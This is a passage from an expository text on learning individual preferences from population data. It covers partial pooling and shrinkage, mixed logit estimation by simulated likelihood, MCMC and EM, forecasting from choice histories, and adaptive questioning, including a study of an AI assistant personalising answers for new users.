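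Pooling data across people can reduce the number of questions each person must answer, but only to a limit. In Jonathan Baxter's 2000 theory of learning from many related tasks, the number of observations required per task is roughly proportional to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks, a reflects what is particular to each task, and b reflects what the tasks have in common. If each person is a task, with a = 4 and b = 100, the requirement per person is proportional to 14 with ten people, 5 with a hundred and 4.1 with a thousand. Recruiting more people after the first hundred hardly shortens each person's questionnaire, but it still gives the learner more information about what kinds of new people to expect.

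## Fitting the population and its members together

After collecting the choices, the learner must estimate both the population parameters and each person's taste parameters. Either set would be easy to estimate if the other were known.

### Alone, together, or in between

Two shortcuts avoid the problem. The first is to fit each person separately. CRAN's guide to the mixed logit notes that this requires many choices per person, which researchers rarely have. Separate fitting also fails if a passenger has always bought the fast ticket, because the value of an hour that best fits those purchases is infinite. The second shortcut is to pool everyone and fit a single set of tastes, which treats all differences between people as noise.

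A hierarchical model does something in between, which statisticians call partial pooling. The simplest case has a formula. Suppose tastes have mean μ and variance τ² across the population, and each of n observations of a person equals that person's taste plus noise with variance σ². If both the tastes and the noise are normally distributed, the best estimate of the person's taste is

weight × (the person's own average) + (1 − weight) × μ, where weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

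When τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and n = 2, the weight is 1 / (1 + 2), or one third. If the population mean is 0 and a person's two observations average 3, the estimate is 1. This pull towards the population mean is called shrinkage. It is weaker when the learner has more observations of the person or when members of the population differ more.

The table gives the expected squared error of each approach for τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, assuming the learner knows the population parameters.

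| Observations per person | Weight on own average | Fitted alone | Pooled | Partially pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With two observations per person, fitting each person separately gives a larger error than ignoring their individual data. Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, but these errors are averages over the population, and for unusual people it can be less accurate than separate fitting. With two observations, someone whose true taste is 3 gets a partial-pooling estimate of 1 on average. The expected squared error for this person is 4.2, compared with 2.0 for separate fitting.

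Choices show the same pattern as the normal formula, though they don't follow it exactly. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, simulated customers whose tastes varied with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the population average for everyone gave an average error of 0.8. Using one choice per customer reduced the error to about 0.72, ten choices to about 0.45, and fifty to about 0.25.

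Shrunken estimates are more alike than the people they describe. In the example with two observations, the true variance is 1, but people's own averages have a variance of 3 and the shrunken estimates have a variance of one third. A learner therefore can't measure the spread of a population by estimating each person and calculating the spread of the results. Three main procedures estimate it properly.

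### Maximum simulated likelihood

In the first procedure, the learner searches for the population parameters that make the observed choices most probable. The mixed logit has no exact formula for the probability of one person's choices, averaged over the tastes that person might have, so the learner approximates it with random draws:

1. Pick trial values for the population's mean and covariance, and draw perhaps 1,000 sets of taste parameters from that distribution.
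2. For each draw, multiply together the softmax probabilities of all the choices one person made.
3. Average these products over the draws to estimate the probability of that person's choices.
4. Do the same for everyone and add up the logarithms.
5. Adjust the trial values to raise the total, and repeat until no adjustment raises it further.

The same draws then give an estimate for each person. Suppose there are just three draws, with an hour valued at £30, £10 and £0, and a passenger has twice paid £10 extra for the fast train. With β = 0.1, the probability of both purchases is 0.78, 0.25 and 0.07 under the three draws. The average of these probabilities, 0.37, is the figure for step 3. Weighting the draws by these probabilities gives an estimate of £23.50 for this passenger, compared with £13.30 for a plain average. Hensher, Greene and Rose (2003) stress in *Using Classical Inference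 Methods to reveal individual-specific parameter estimates* that these individual estimates are a by-product of fitting the population.

The main attraction is flexibility. Huber and Train (2000), in *On the Similarity of Classical and Bayesian Estimates of Individual Mean Partworths*, note that a researcher who wants a different population distribution only has to change the line of code that makes the draws. However, the search may stop at a local peak or fail to find an improvement that exists, a problem Huber and Train had particularly with lognormal distributions.

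Using too few draws is another risk. Akınç and Vandebroek, in *Estimating the mixed logit model by maximum simulated likelihood and hierarchical Bayes*, found that three software packages default to 40, 50 and 100 draws, and their simulations show that these numbers are too small when people differ a lot. Chiou and Walker examine how simulation noise can mask an identification problem, so that the software reports definite estimates even though the data can't determine them.

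### Hierarchical Bayes by Markov chain Monte Carlo

The second procedure treats the population parameters as uncertain too. The learner gives them a prior and then generates thousands of combinations of population parameters and individual tastes, with more probable combinations appearing more often. The method for generating them is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each combination is a random modification of the one before. The version that Akınç and Vandebroek describe repeats three steps:

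1. Draw a population mean from a normal distribution centred on the average of everyone's current tastes. Its covariance is the current population covariance divided by the number of people.
2. Draw a population covariance from a distribution that depends on how widely the current tastes are scattered around that mean.
3. Propose a small random change to each person's tastes. Multiply the probability of the person's choices by the population density, for both the new tastes and the old, and divide the new product by the old one. If the ratio is above 1, accept the change. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.

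Suppose the current draw for the value of an hour of a passenger's time is £10 and the proposal is £30, in a population with a mean of £15 and a standard deviation of £10. The population density at £30 is 0.37 times the density at £10. But if the passenger has bought two fast tickets, those purchases are 3.1 times as probable at £30 as at £10. The product of these two ratios is 1.14, which is above 1, so the learner accepts the change. If the passenger had bought only one fast ticket, the product would be 0.65, and the learner would accept the change with probability 0.65.

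The first rounds depend on the arbitrary starting values, so researchers discard them. In *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial Logit Models*, Bansal, Krueger and colleagues (2019) ran two chains of 100,000 rounds, dropped the first half of each and kept every fifth round of the rest, which left 20,000 in total. The standard check, which Bierlaire (2025) describes in *Bayesian Estimation for Discrete Choice Models*, is to start several chains far apart and see whether they end up covering the same values. Bierlaire also describes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to make longer and better-aimed moves and is now the default in much Bayesian software. Bansal and colleagues tried it in 2019 and found it too slow for their samples.

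Each round the researcher keeps describes a complete population. To predict a newcomer's choices, the researcher draws people from each of these populations and averages their choice probabilities. This average approximates the double integral for the predictive probability, so it accounts for uncertainty about the population.

Huber and Train see two computational advantages in this approach. It doesn't require maximizing a function, and estimating many covariances adds little work. Six tastes have 21 distinct variances and covariances. Researchers who use maximum likelihood often set the covariances to zero to save time, but then they can't infer one taste from another.

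The disadvantage is that the prior can affect the answer. Akınç and Vandebroek simulated 200 people making 18 choices each and tried 15 priors for the population covariance. The most common type, the inverse Wishart, gives very little probability to small variances and links large variances to extreme correlations. Several standard versions performed badly when people's tastes were similar, so a learner who accepts the default may find differences that aren't there. The estimates of individual tastes hardly depended on the prior, so they can look fine even when the description of the population is wrong. Bierlaire suggests comparing each parameter's spread before and after seeing the data. If it has barely changed, the answer came mostly from the prior.

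Studies disagree about whether this procedure is more accurate than maximum simulated likelihood. Akınç and Vandebroek found it more accurate in almost all their simulations, even with a poor prior and with 1,000 draws for the likelihood method. Bansal and colleagues found the two about equally accurate on simulated choices between vehicles. They used larger samples and wrote their own code for both methods, which may explain why the studies disagree. In one of their scenarios, with 2,000 people making ten choices each, the likelihood method took three times as long. They also tested variational Bayes, which replaces the random draws with a simpler distribution fitted to the posterior. The best version was up to 16 times as fast as the other two methods and nearly as accurate.

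In one scenario from the same simulations, increasing the number of people from 500 to 2,000, with five choices each, halved the error in the estimated population covariance but reduced the error in estimated individual tastes only from 0.85 to 0.83. With 500 people making ten choices each, the error in individual tastes fell to 0.72.

### Empirical Bayes by averaging posteriors

Empirical Bayes means estimating the population distribution from the data and then using it as the prior for each individual. Maximum simulated likelihood already does this when it conditions on a person's choices. A third procedure gives the same kind of estimate without a general search and can be done by hand in small cases.

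It relies on an identity: the right prior equals the average of the individual posteriors. To see why, write h for a pattern of choices and w for a person's tastes. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for someone who made choices h is p(w) × P(h | w) / P(h). To average over the population, weight each pattern by how common it is, which is P(h) if the model is right:

Σₕ P(h) × p(w) × P(h | w) / P(h) = p(w) × Σₕ P(h | w) = p(w)

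The P(h) terms cancel, and the probabilities of all the patterns add up to one. The identity holds only approximately in a finite sample. Researchers also use it to test fitted models.

The identity doesn't give the prior directly, because calculating the posteriors requires a prior. But the learner can guess a prior, calculate everyone's posterior, use the average of those posteriors as the next prior, and repeat. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* shows that this procedure is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), the two-step method that Chajewska and Koller used to fit their subpopulations. It also proves that, with exact posteriors and unlimited data, no round makes the fit worse. The paper extends the procedure to models without a usable formula for P(h | w).

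Suppose a population contains two types of people: A-lovers, who pick A with probability 0.9, and B-lovers, who pick A with probability 0.1. Ten people each choose between A and B twice. Six pick A both times, two pick each option once, and two pick B both times. The learner estimates the share of A-lovers, starting from a guess of 0.50.

An A-lover picks AA with probability 0.81 and a B-lover with probability 0.01. With a prior of 0.50, each person who picked AA is therefore an A-lover with probability 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988. For each person who picked BB, the probability is 0.012. Both types are equally likely to pick a mixed pair, so the probability stays at 0.50 for each person who did. The average over all ten people is (6 × 0.988 + 2 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.012) / 10 = 0.695, which becomes the prior for the next round.

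| Round | Prior share | A-lover if AA | A-lover if mixed | A-lover if BB | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.988 | 0.500 | 0.012 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.695 | 0.995 | 0.695 | 0.027 | 0.741 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.996 | 0.741 | 0.034 | 0.753 |

Each round removes about three quarters of the remaining error, and the share of A-lovers, s, settles near 0.756. We can check this using only the matching pairs, since mixed pairs give no information about type. The expected fraction of AA pairs among matching pairs is (0.01 + 0.8s) / 0.82. Six of the eight matching pairs are AA, so setting this fraction equal to 0.75 gives s = 0.75625.

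The starting guess must not be 0 or 1. If a type's prior probability is zero, its posterior probability under Bayes' rule is also zero, so the share would never change. Those two values also satisfy the averaging rule, even though they fit the data badly.

The fitted share also gives an estimate of each person's probability of choosing A next time.

| Person's choices | Fitted alone | Pooled | Partially pooled |
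|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| BB | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

Shrinkage looks different here from the normal case. The estimates for people who picked BB end up close to the B-lovers' 0.1, not part of the way to the overall average. The estimates for people with mixed pairs move away from 0.50, because the model contains nobody who is indifferent. If such people exist, their estimates will be wrong.

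Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, applies the same calculation to mixed logits. The researcher sets up a grid of possible tastes and treats each point as a type. The grid can have hundreds of thousands of points because the researcher calculates each person's choice probabilities only once per point. Because the types are fixed, the search can't get stuck at an inferior local maximum. But Train found that results such as the average taste depended heavily on how far the grid extended.

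In another version, the procedure also estimates the types' tastes. Train fitted this version to the choices of 508 Californians between conventional and alternative-fuel cars. Eight types gave the best score on the Bayesian information criterion, while 25 gave the best score on a criterion with a milder penalty for extra parameters. With eight types, the estimates for individual types were imprecise. One type had an estimated share of 10.7 per cent with a standard error of 5.7 percentage points, and its tastes were even less certain. Most of the average tastes across all eight types were estimated much more precisely. EM produces only a best estimate, so Train had to measure this uncertainty by refitting the model to random resamples of the data. This version can also stop at a local peak.

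### Two methods on the same customers

Huber and Train tested whether the choice between maximum simulated likelihood and hierarchical Bayes matters in practice. They used a survey of 361 residential electricity customers, who each made 12 choices among four hypothetical suppliers. The suppliers differed in price, contract length, how well known the company was, and whether rates varied by time of day or season. Huber and Train used both methods to fit a mixed logit with normally distributed tastes to each customer's first 11 choices, and to estimate each customer's tastes.

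| Taste | Average, maximum likelihood | Average, Bayesian | Correlation across customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cent more per kilowatt-hour | −1.04 | −1.12 | 0.975 |
| One more year of contract | −0.26 | −0.29 | 0.988 |
| Local utility, not an unfamiliar company | 2.71 | 2.82 | 0.985 |
| Well-known company, not an unfamiliar one | 2.09 | 2.19 | 0.978 |

The Bayesian estimates are all slightly larger, mostly because of a difference in scale. Dividing them by the price taste nearly removes the gap. The average customer would pay about 2.6 cents more per kilowatt-hour for the local utility by one method and 2.5 cents by the other. The two methods also predicted the twelfth choice about equally well.

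For given population parameters, both methods use the same formula for a customer's tastes, so their estimates can differ only through those parameters. The estimates agree closely because nearly 4,000 choices left little doubt about the parameters. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are right, since any error in the model would affect both methods.

Elshiewy, Zenetti and Boztug (2017) repeated the comparison on six more data sets in *Differences Between Classical and Bayesian Estimates for Mixed Logit Models*. The classical and Bayesian estimates were again similar, but less so for cross-sectional data than for panel data, in which researchers observe the same people repeatedly. This is as expected, because one choice per person gives less information about how people differ, so the estimates depend more on the method.

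Classical (non-Bayesian) and Bayesian methods still interpret probability distributions differently. According to Hensher and colleagues, randomness represents real differences between people in the classical view and the analyst's uncertainty in the Bayesian view. A hierarchical model includes both, because the analyst is also uncertain about the distribution of those differences.

### When there are few people

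A learner who plugs in the best estimate of the population parameters ignores the uncertainty about them. This hardly matters with 361 customers but can matter a great deal with ten people.

In the example with two types, the best estimate of the share of A-lovers was 0.756. Full Bayes, starting with every share equally likely, gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.40 to 0.94. The probability that one newcomer first chooses A is 0.71 using the best estimate and 0.66 using the full posterior, a modest difference. For a hundred newcomers, the best estimate gives a forecast of about 71 choosing A, with a standard deviation of 5, and the full posterior gives 66, with a standard deviation of 12. The full posterior's standard deviation is much larger because it accounts for possible error in the estimated share, which would shift the forecast for all hundred in the same direction.

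Plugging in fails most severely when the best estimate is at an extreme. If all ten people had picked AA, the best estimate of the share of A-lovers would be 1, and the learner would rule out B-lovers. Even after a newcomer picked B twice, or fifty times, the learner would still give A a probability of 0.90 next time. Full Bayes, again starting with every share equally likely, would give A a probability of 0.19 after two Bs.

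The normal model has the same weakness. The usual estimate of τ² subtracts the variance due to noise from the variance of people's averages, and sets any negative result to zero. With τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and two observations per person, the estimate is zero in about a quarter of samples of ten people, but in fewer than one in 200 samples of a hundred people. When the estimate is zero, the learner concludes that everyone has the same taste and ignores whatever a newcomer does.

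Researchers who prefer maximum likelihood can allow for some of this uncertainty. Revelt and Train draw many values of the population parameters from a normal distribution around the best estimate and average the results. But this normal approximation is reliable only in large samples, and the correction matters most in small ones. Full Bayes doesn't need the approximation, though with only ten people its forecasts depend heavily on the prior for the population parameters.

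## Predicting a newcomer and choosing what to ask

After fitting the population distribution, the learner can predict a newcomer's choices from the same draws it used to approximate that distribution. It doesn't need to settle on a single estimate of the newcomer's tastes first. If the newcomer is willing to answer questions, the learner can also use the distribution to decide which ones to ask.

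### A forecast as a ratio

Revelt and Train calculate the forecast by dividing one probability by another. The top is the probability of the person's past choices together with the new one, and the bottom is the probability of the past choices alone. With draws w₁, …, w_R from the population distribution, this is

P(next | past) ≈ Σᵣ P(past | wᵣ) × P(next | wᵣ) / Σᵣ P(past | wᵣ)

The example of maximum simulated likelihood used three draws for the value of an hour (£30, £10 and £0) and a passenger who had twice paid £10 extra for the fast train. Averaged over the draws, the probability of two such purchases is 0.366 and the probability of three is 0.276, so the forecast probability of a third purchase is 0.276 / 0.366 = 0.75. For a passenger with no history, the denominator is 1 and the forecast is the population average, 0.55.

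Past choices can also help predict a choice unlike them. If the extra fare rises to £20, the same two purchases raise the predicted probability that this passenger buys a fast ticket from 0.37 to 0.59, although nobody has yet seen the passenger face that fare.

Revelt and Train average this forecast over many plausible values of the population parameters, which is right for a person whose choices helped to fit the population. For a newcomer, the learner should average the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, which gives more weight to populations that make the newcomer's choices likely. The difference is often small. In the clerk's original example with populations A and B, averaging separately changes the forecast after one fast ticket from 0.725 to 0.729.

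### What past choices added in an electricity survey

The last column gives the share of the variation in tastes that the individual estimates capture in Revelt and Train's simulation, mentioned earlier. The true variance is 1, so this share is the square of the estimates' reported standard deviation. These are best-case results because the learner was given the true population distribution.

| Choices seen per customer | Average error in a taste | Variation captured |
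|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.35 | 79% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 91% |

Ten choices recover about two thirds of the variation, and the next forty add less than a quarter.

Revelt and Train then studied real electricity customers, apparently the same 361 that Huber and Train studied, with 8 to 12 choices each. They held out each customer's last choice and fitted four distributions of taste to the rest: normal, uniform, triangular, and a combination of normals and lognormals. The combination fitted best. It used lognormals for the dislike of prices that vary by time of day or season, because these tastes should have the same sign for everyone.

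The individual estimates differed enough to matter to a supplier. The average customer disliked long contracts, but the first customer in the data would pay about 0.2 cents more per kilowatt-hour for each extra year of guaranteed prices. The average customer would also pay 0.7 cents more for the local utility than for a well-known company, while the third customer would pay about 0.6 cents more for the well-known company.

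For the last choice, a random guess would give the chosen supplier a probability of 0.25. The population distribution alone gave it 0.35 on average, and adding the customer's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The probability rose by an average of 0.26 for 260 customers and fell by an average of 0.12 for the other 101.

Revelt and Train suggest several reasons for the falls. The survey designers made each choice different from the others, so the last one may have involved trade-offs that a customer had not faced before. The model also left out features that didn't matter to customers as a whole but may have mattered to some. Some customers may also have answered erratically.

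They also mention chance, which could account for much of it. The passenger with two fast tickets has a 0.75 probability of buying a third. One time in four, such a passenger buys a slow ticket instead, and the forecast that used the history scores worse than the one that ignored it. Even a perfect model would therefore produce some falls, and 28 per cent is not obviously too many.

Replacing each customer's range of possible tastes with its average appeared to improve the predictions further. When Revelt and Train did this, the mean probability of the chosen supplier rose from 0.50 to 0.55. They thought that their method might overstate the uncertainty, or that the rise might come from the curvature of the softmax formula. But the rise is not good evidence of better forecasts, because exaggerating a forecast can also raise this figure. If the passenger really buys a fast ticket with probability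 0.75, an honest forecast gives the chosen ticket an average probability of 0.63, while a forecast of 0.79 gives it 0.65.

Data from all 361 customers were also used to fit the population distribution, so none of them was strictly a newcomer. The study shows that a person's history improves forecasts of their next choice, but testing how well the population distribution predicts newcomers requires leaving some people out of the fitting.

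### People left out of the fitting

Hess and van Cranenburgh (2025), in *Model fit vs prediction performance*, used two data sets, one of real choices and one of hypothetical ones. They divided the people into five groups and predicted each group's choices from a model fitted to the other four. In the data on real choices, a typical person in the fitting sample had made 23 choices.

The mixed logit fitted those people far better than a plain logit, which gives everyone the same tastes. Its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the data, was 986 points higher. But for people whose choices it hadn't been fitted to, it gave the options they chose an average probability of 0.739, compared with 0.778 for the plain logit. It also did worse on a logarithmic score, which doesn't reward exaggerated probabilities. Hess and van Cranenburgh cite several earlier studies in which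 a mixed logit fitted better but didn't predict better.

They explain the result with an example in which half of people choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. As with the two camps discussed earlier, a single choice by a stranger doesn't distinguish this population from one in which everyone is indifferent. A model with both types does better only when the same person chooses again, because it gives two matching choices a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5. This improves its fit to data with many choices by each person, but doesn't help it predict a stranger's single choice. In both data sets, more than 90 per cent of every mixture's gain in fit came from explaining why a person's choices resemble one another.

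This explains why the mixed logit might do no better than the plain one. It did worse because its assumed distribution had the wrong shape. The fitting procedure can match how consistent people are only by adjusting the spread of tastes, and it may make that spread too wide. The normal distribution failed in the same way in the earlier example of two camps. Its spread matched people's consistency, but its forecast after a price rise was wrong.

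The distortion grew with the number of choices per person. When Hess and van Cranenburgh shortened the histories in the first data set, the mixed logit predicted strangers' single choices better than the plain logit, but it lost this advantage once the histories reached somewhere between ten and fifteen choices. In the survey of hypothetical choices, with five per person, the mixtures predicted strangers' single choices slightly better, by an amount equal to 2 to 8 per cent of their gain in fit. So the repeated choices that reveal how much people differ can also make forecasts about strangers worse if the model has the wrong shape. Hess and van Cranenburgh recommend reporting how well a fitted mixture predicts single choices, which takes only one more calculation.

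Once the forecast could use some of the new person's own choices, the ranking reversed, and the mixtures' lead grew with each choice. A good population distribution also helps to forecast several choices together for someone whose choices haven't been observed. If two equally common types of commuter buy a fast ticket each day with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that a new commuter buys fast tickets on all five days of a week is 0.30. Five independent forecasts of 0.5 would give 0.03. To simulate such a week, the learner has to draw a commuter's tastes once and keep them for all five days.

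### What one purchase is worth

Shops have a financial reason to learn from a customer's first purchase, because a coupon is wasted on someone who would have bought anyway. Suppose a shop earns £3 on each sale of a brand, or £2 if the customer uses a £1 coupon. Half the customers are loyal and buy with probability 0.9, or 0.95 with a coupon. The others buy with probability 0.1, or 0.6 with a coupon. On average, a coupon loses the shop 80p if it goes to a loyal customer and gains it 90p if it goes to one of the others. Sending coupons to everyone therefore gains an average of only 5p per customer.

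If the shop sends coupons only to customers who didn't buy last time, nine in ten coupons go to the second group. The average gain across all customers is then about 37p. Knowing every customer's type would raise it only to 45p.

Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, made this kind of calculation with a choice model fitted to household purchases. Choosing each household's coupon from a single observed purchase gained 50 per cent more net revenue than sending everyone the same coupon. Using even fairly short purchase histories gained 2.5 times as much as the blanket offer. The most popular electronic coupon systems of the time used only one purchase, so they missed much of the available gain.

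These figures are expected revenues under the fitted model, not the results of a coupon campaign. Rossi and Allenby (2003), in *Bayesian Statistics and Marketing*, describe how to calculate them. For each set of information, such as one purchase or a full history, the learner finds the most profitable offer, allowing for its remaining uncertainty, then compares the expected profits. Rossi and Allenby warn that a learner that uses a single best estimate of each household's tastes will tend to overstate both the profits and the value of the information. Uncertainty about those tastes is often large, because shop records rarely contain more than 20 purchases per household in a product category.

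### Choosing a question

Asking a question gives the learner more control than waiting for a purchase, but it uses up the newcomer's patience. Different types of people answer a good question differently. The table compares three questions for a newcomer who is equally likely to be either of two types. The last column gives the expected reduction in uncertainty about the newcomer's type, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

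| | Type 1 says yes | Type 2 says yes | Best guess at type is right | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Question B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 55% | 0.01 bits |
| Question C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 bits |

After question B, the learner still does best to guess type 1 if the answer is yes and type 2 if it is no. This guess is right for 90 per cent of type 1 but only 20 per cent of type 2, or 55 per cent on average. The learner shouldn't simply ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict, because the answer to question C is as unpredictable as a coin toss but gives no information about the person.

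The learner needs the population distribution to fill in such a table. Without knowing how the types answer, it can't tell whether question A or question B is better to ask.

Information about tastes is useful only if it could change what the learner does. Chajewska and colleagues therefore choose questions by their expected effect on a decision. In their application, the decision was which prenatal test to have, if any, and what to do after the result. Their method starts with the distribution of utilities among women who have already been interviewed and finds the strategy with the highest expected utility. The value of a yes-or-no question is

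P(yes) × (best expected utility after yes) + P(no) × (best expected utility after no) − (best expected utility now)

The method asks the question with the highest value, updates the distribution and repeats. To decide when to stop, it draws possible utility functions from the current distribution, finds the best strategy for each, and calculates how much worse the current recommendation would be than those strategies on average. It stops when this expected loss falls below a chosen threshold.

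Each question offers a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise. In a traditional interview, the interviewer keeps changing s until the patient is indifferent, then moves on to the next outcome. The adaptive method can change to a different outcome after every answer. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, if a person's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most valuable s is always one at which two strategies tie for best, so only a short list of the infinitely many values needs checking.

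They tested the method on the 51 women from their earlier work, each time learning the distribution from four fifths of the women and advising the remaining fifth as newcomers. The method needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one, depending on the mother's age. On a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, the average loss from following the advice was 0.01 to 0.04 with the looser threshold and at most 0.015 with the stricter one. The largest loss for any woman was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one, so a few women would have received poor advice after the shorter interview.

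An earlier method, in *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), grouped previous patients' utility functions into clusters and used a few simple questions to place a new patient in one. The adaptive method needed far fewer questions for a similar or smaller loss. Its questions were also easier, because they were usually far from the woman's indifference point, where people make the most mistakes.

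The test was easier than interviewing real patients because the answers came from utilities that the women had already given. The method treated every answer as correct, so a single mistake by a real patient could have ruled out her true preferences. But 51 women were too few to learn how utilities for different outcomes are related, so the method could not use an answer about one outcome to learn about the others. A larger database might have shortened the interviews further.

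### Questions that are worth asking only in sequence

Choosing one question at a time can also make the learner stop too soon. Suppose that 90 per cent of the population is type 1 and the learner has to recommend the option that suits the newcomer's type. Without asking anything, it recommends type 1's option and is right 90 per cent of the time. After a yes to question A, it would be more confident in the same recommendation. After a no, the two types would be equally likely, so switching would not help. The learner would still be right 90 per cent of the time on average, so the question has no value by the formula above.

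A second question of the same quality can change the recommendation, because two noes make type 2 nine times as likely as type 1. With both questions, the learner is right for 97.2 per cent of people overall and 81 per cent of type 2. A learner that judged each question on its own would ask neither, and would give everyone of type 2 the wrong recommendation.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, identifies this weakness in the method of Chajewska and colleagues and treats the whole interview as one problem. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models decisions made in stages when the true state of the world is hidden. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, and at each stage the learner either asks another question or makes its recommendation. The model includes a penalty for each question and allows for wrong answers.

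In the example, the learner needs the second question only after a no, which happens 18 per cent of the time, so the interview averages 1.18 questions. The interview raises the chance of a correct recommendation by 0.072. If a correct recommendation is worth £100, the interview is worthwhile if each question costs less than about £6.

Planning ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible interviews multiplies with each question. Boutilier approximates the value of each question in advance, so that the computer can respond quickly during the interview. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, instead use Monte Carlo tree search during the interview to explore the most promising sequences of questions and answers. In their computational tests, this reduced uncertainty more than the simpler rules they compared it with. But they start from a uniform prior,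 so their results show the benefit of planning without knowledge of the population.

### Adaptive questions about losses

The largest tests with real people come from economics. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, used adaptive questions to measure how people in the United States feel about losing money. In their utility function, a gain of x is worth x^ρ and a loss of x is worth −λ × x^ρ. Most earlier studies had found that most people are loss averse, meaning that their λ is above 1. People with λ below 1 are loss tolerant and may accept gambles that lose money on average.

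Each question offered a choice between a fixed amount and a gamble with two equally likely results. The method chose the question expected to give the most information about λ and ρ, given the person's previous answers. According to Chapman and colleagues' online appendix, the survey website couldn't do these calculations while people waited, so the researchers simulated the possible answers in advance and mapped out which question should follow each one. A full map for 20 questions would have had over 500,000 routes, so they used a coarse grid of possible tastes to choose the questions and a finer one for the final estimates.

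Chapman and colleagues took the range of their prior for λ, 0.1 to 4.5, from earlier laboratory studies. Their final estimates started with every value in that range equally likely, which gave a person only about a 20 per cent chance of being loss tolerant. Yet after 20 questions, they classed 57 per cent of a representative sample of 1,000 adults as loss tolerant, compared with 32 per cent of students who took a very similar survey.

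The difference also shows up without fitting a model, in the answers to one question that everyone was asked. It offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, which someone with ρ = 1 should accept only if their λ is below 0.83. In the representative sample, 60 per cent accepted, compared with 28 per cent of the students. A group of 87 experts had predicted 31 per cent for the students, which was close, and 30 per cent for the general public, which was far too low.

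The study shows how adaptive questions can correct a prior based on the wrong population. They worked here because the prior's range included loss tolerance, even though the prior treated it as unlikely. If the range had started at 1, no number of questions could have revealed loss tolerance. A fixed questionnaire can fail in a similar way. An earlier population study offered participants 56 gambles, none of which lost money on average, so it had little chance of identifying people who would accept gambles that did. The adaptive method offered the worst gambles only to people who had already accepted bad ones.

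The prior still had some influence when there were fewer answers. In surveys with ten questions, 47 to 55 per cent of people were classed as loss tolerant. Chapman and colleagues think this share is slightly lower because ten answers don't always move an estimate far enough from the prior mean of 2.3. The ten-question estimates were moderately stable. Of the people classed as loss tolerant in one survey, 71 per cent were classed the same way about six months later.

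*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* introduces the method and reports that, in simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 people, the method was also faster, and its estimates of attitudes to risk and delay were more stable over time. People could answer dishonestly to get more profitable questions later, but Chapman and colleagues cite evidence that even sophisticated participants don't do this after being told that they could.

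### The population model or the questions

The benefit of an adaptive interview could come from knowing the population or from choosing good questions. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, which studied how an AI assistant can learn what kind of answer a new user wants. For any task, the user might care about any of 15 features of the answer, such as its level of detail or use of analogies, but typically cares about only two to four. Five questions chosen at random would mostly be about features that don't matter to the user.

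The CAPE system first learns which preferences go together, using the complete preferences of earlier users. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then asks a new user five questions, and after each answer it updates its forecast for all 15 features, including those it never asks about. On tasks that CAPE had not seen before, its final responses scored 80.8 per cent for matching users' preferences. A system that learned by trial and error which questions to ask scored 68.5 per cent, even though it had 8 billion parameters and CAPE's preference model had about 12,000.

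Most of CAPE's advantage came from the population model. Choosing each question based on earlier answers saved only about one question per conversation. This fits the examples above. When preferences are strongly related, almost any answer helps predict the rest, so the choice of question matters less.

CAPE had one advantage in the comparison: it learned from complete lists of users' preferences, which few real organisations have, while its rival learned only from how well each final response turned out. The users were also simulated and gave short, direct answers, but a real person might not know what they want until they see it.

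When no preferences from earlier users are available to form the learner's prior, *Agentic-Priors* proposes using language models to supply one.

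## Using neural networks to learn the population

The methods described so far work out each person's posterior separately. A learner with millions of customers, or with a model too complicated to give a formula for the posterior, can instead train a neural network to turn a record of choices directly into a distribution over taste parameters. Statisticians call this amortised inference, because the learner does most of the computation once, during training, and reuses the result for everyone it later predicts. Developers of language models use the same idea to adapt to a new user's tastes after a few comparisons.

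### Training a network to apply Bayes' rule

*PriorGuide* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The learner draws taste parameters from a prior, simulates the choices of a person with those tastes, and repeats this many times. It then trains a network to predict the tastes from the choices. For each simulated person, the network's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true tastes. The average score is highest when the network returns the exact posterior.

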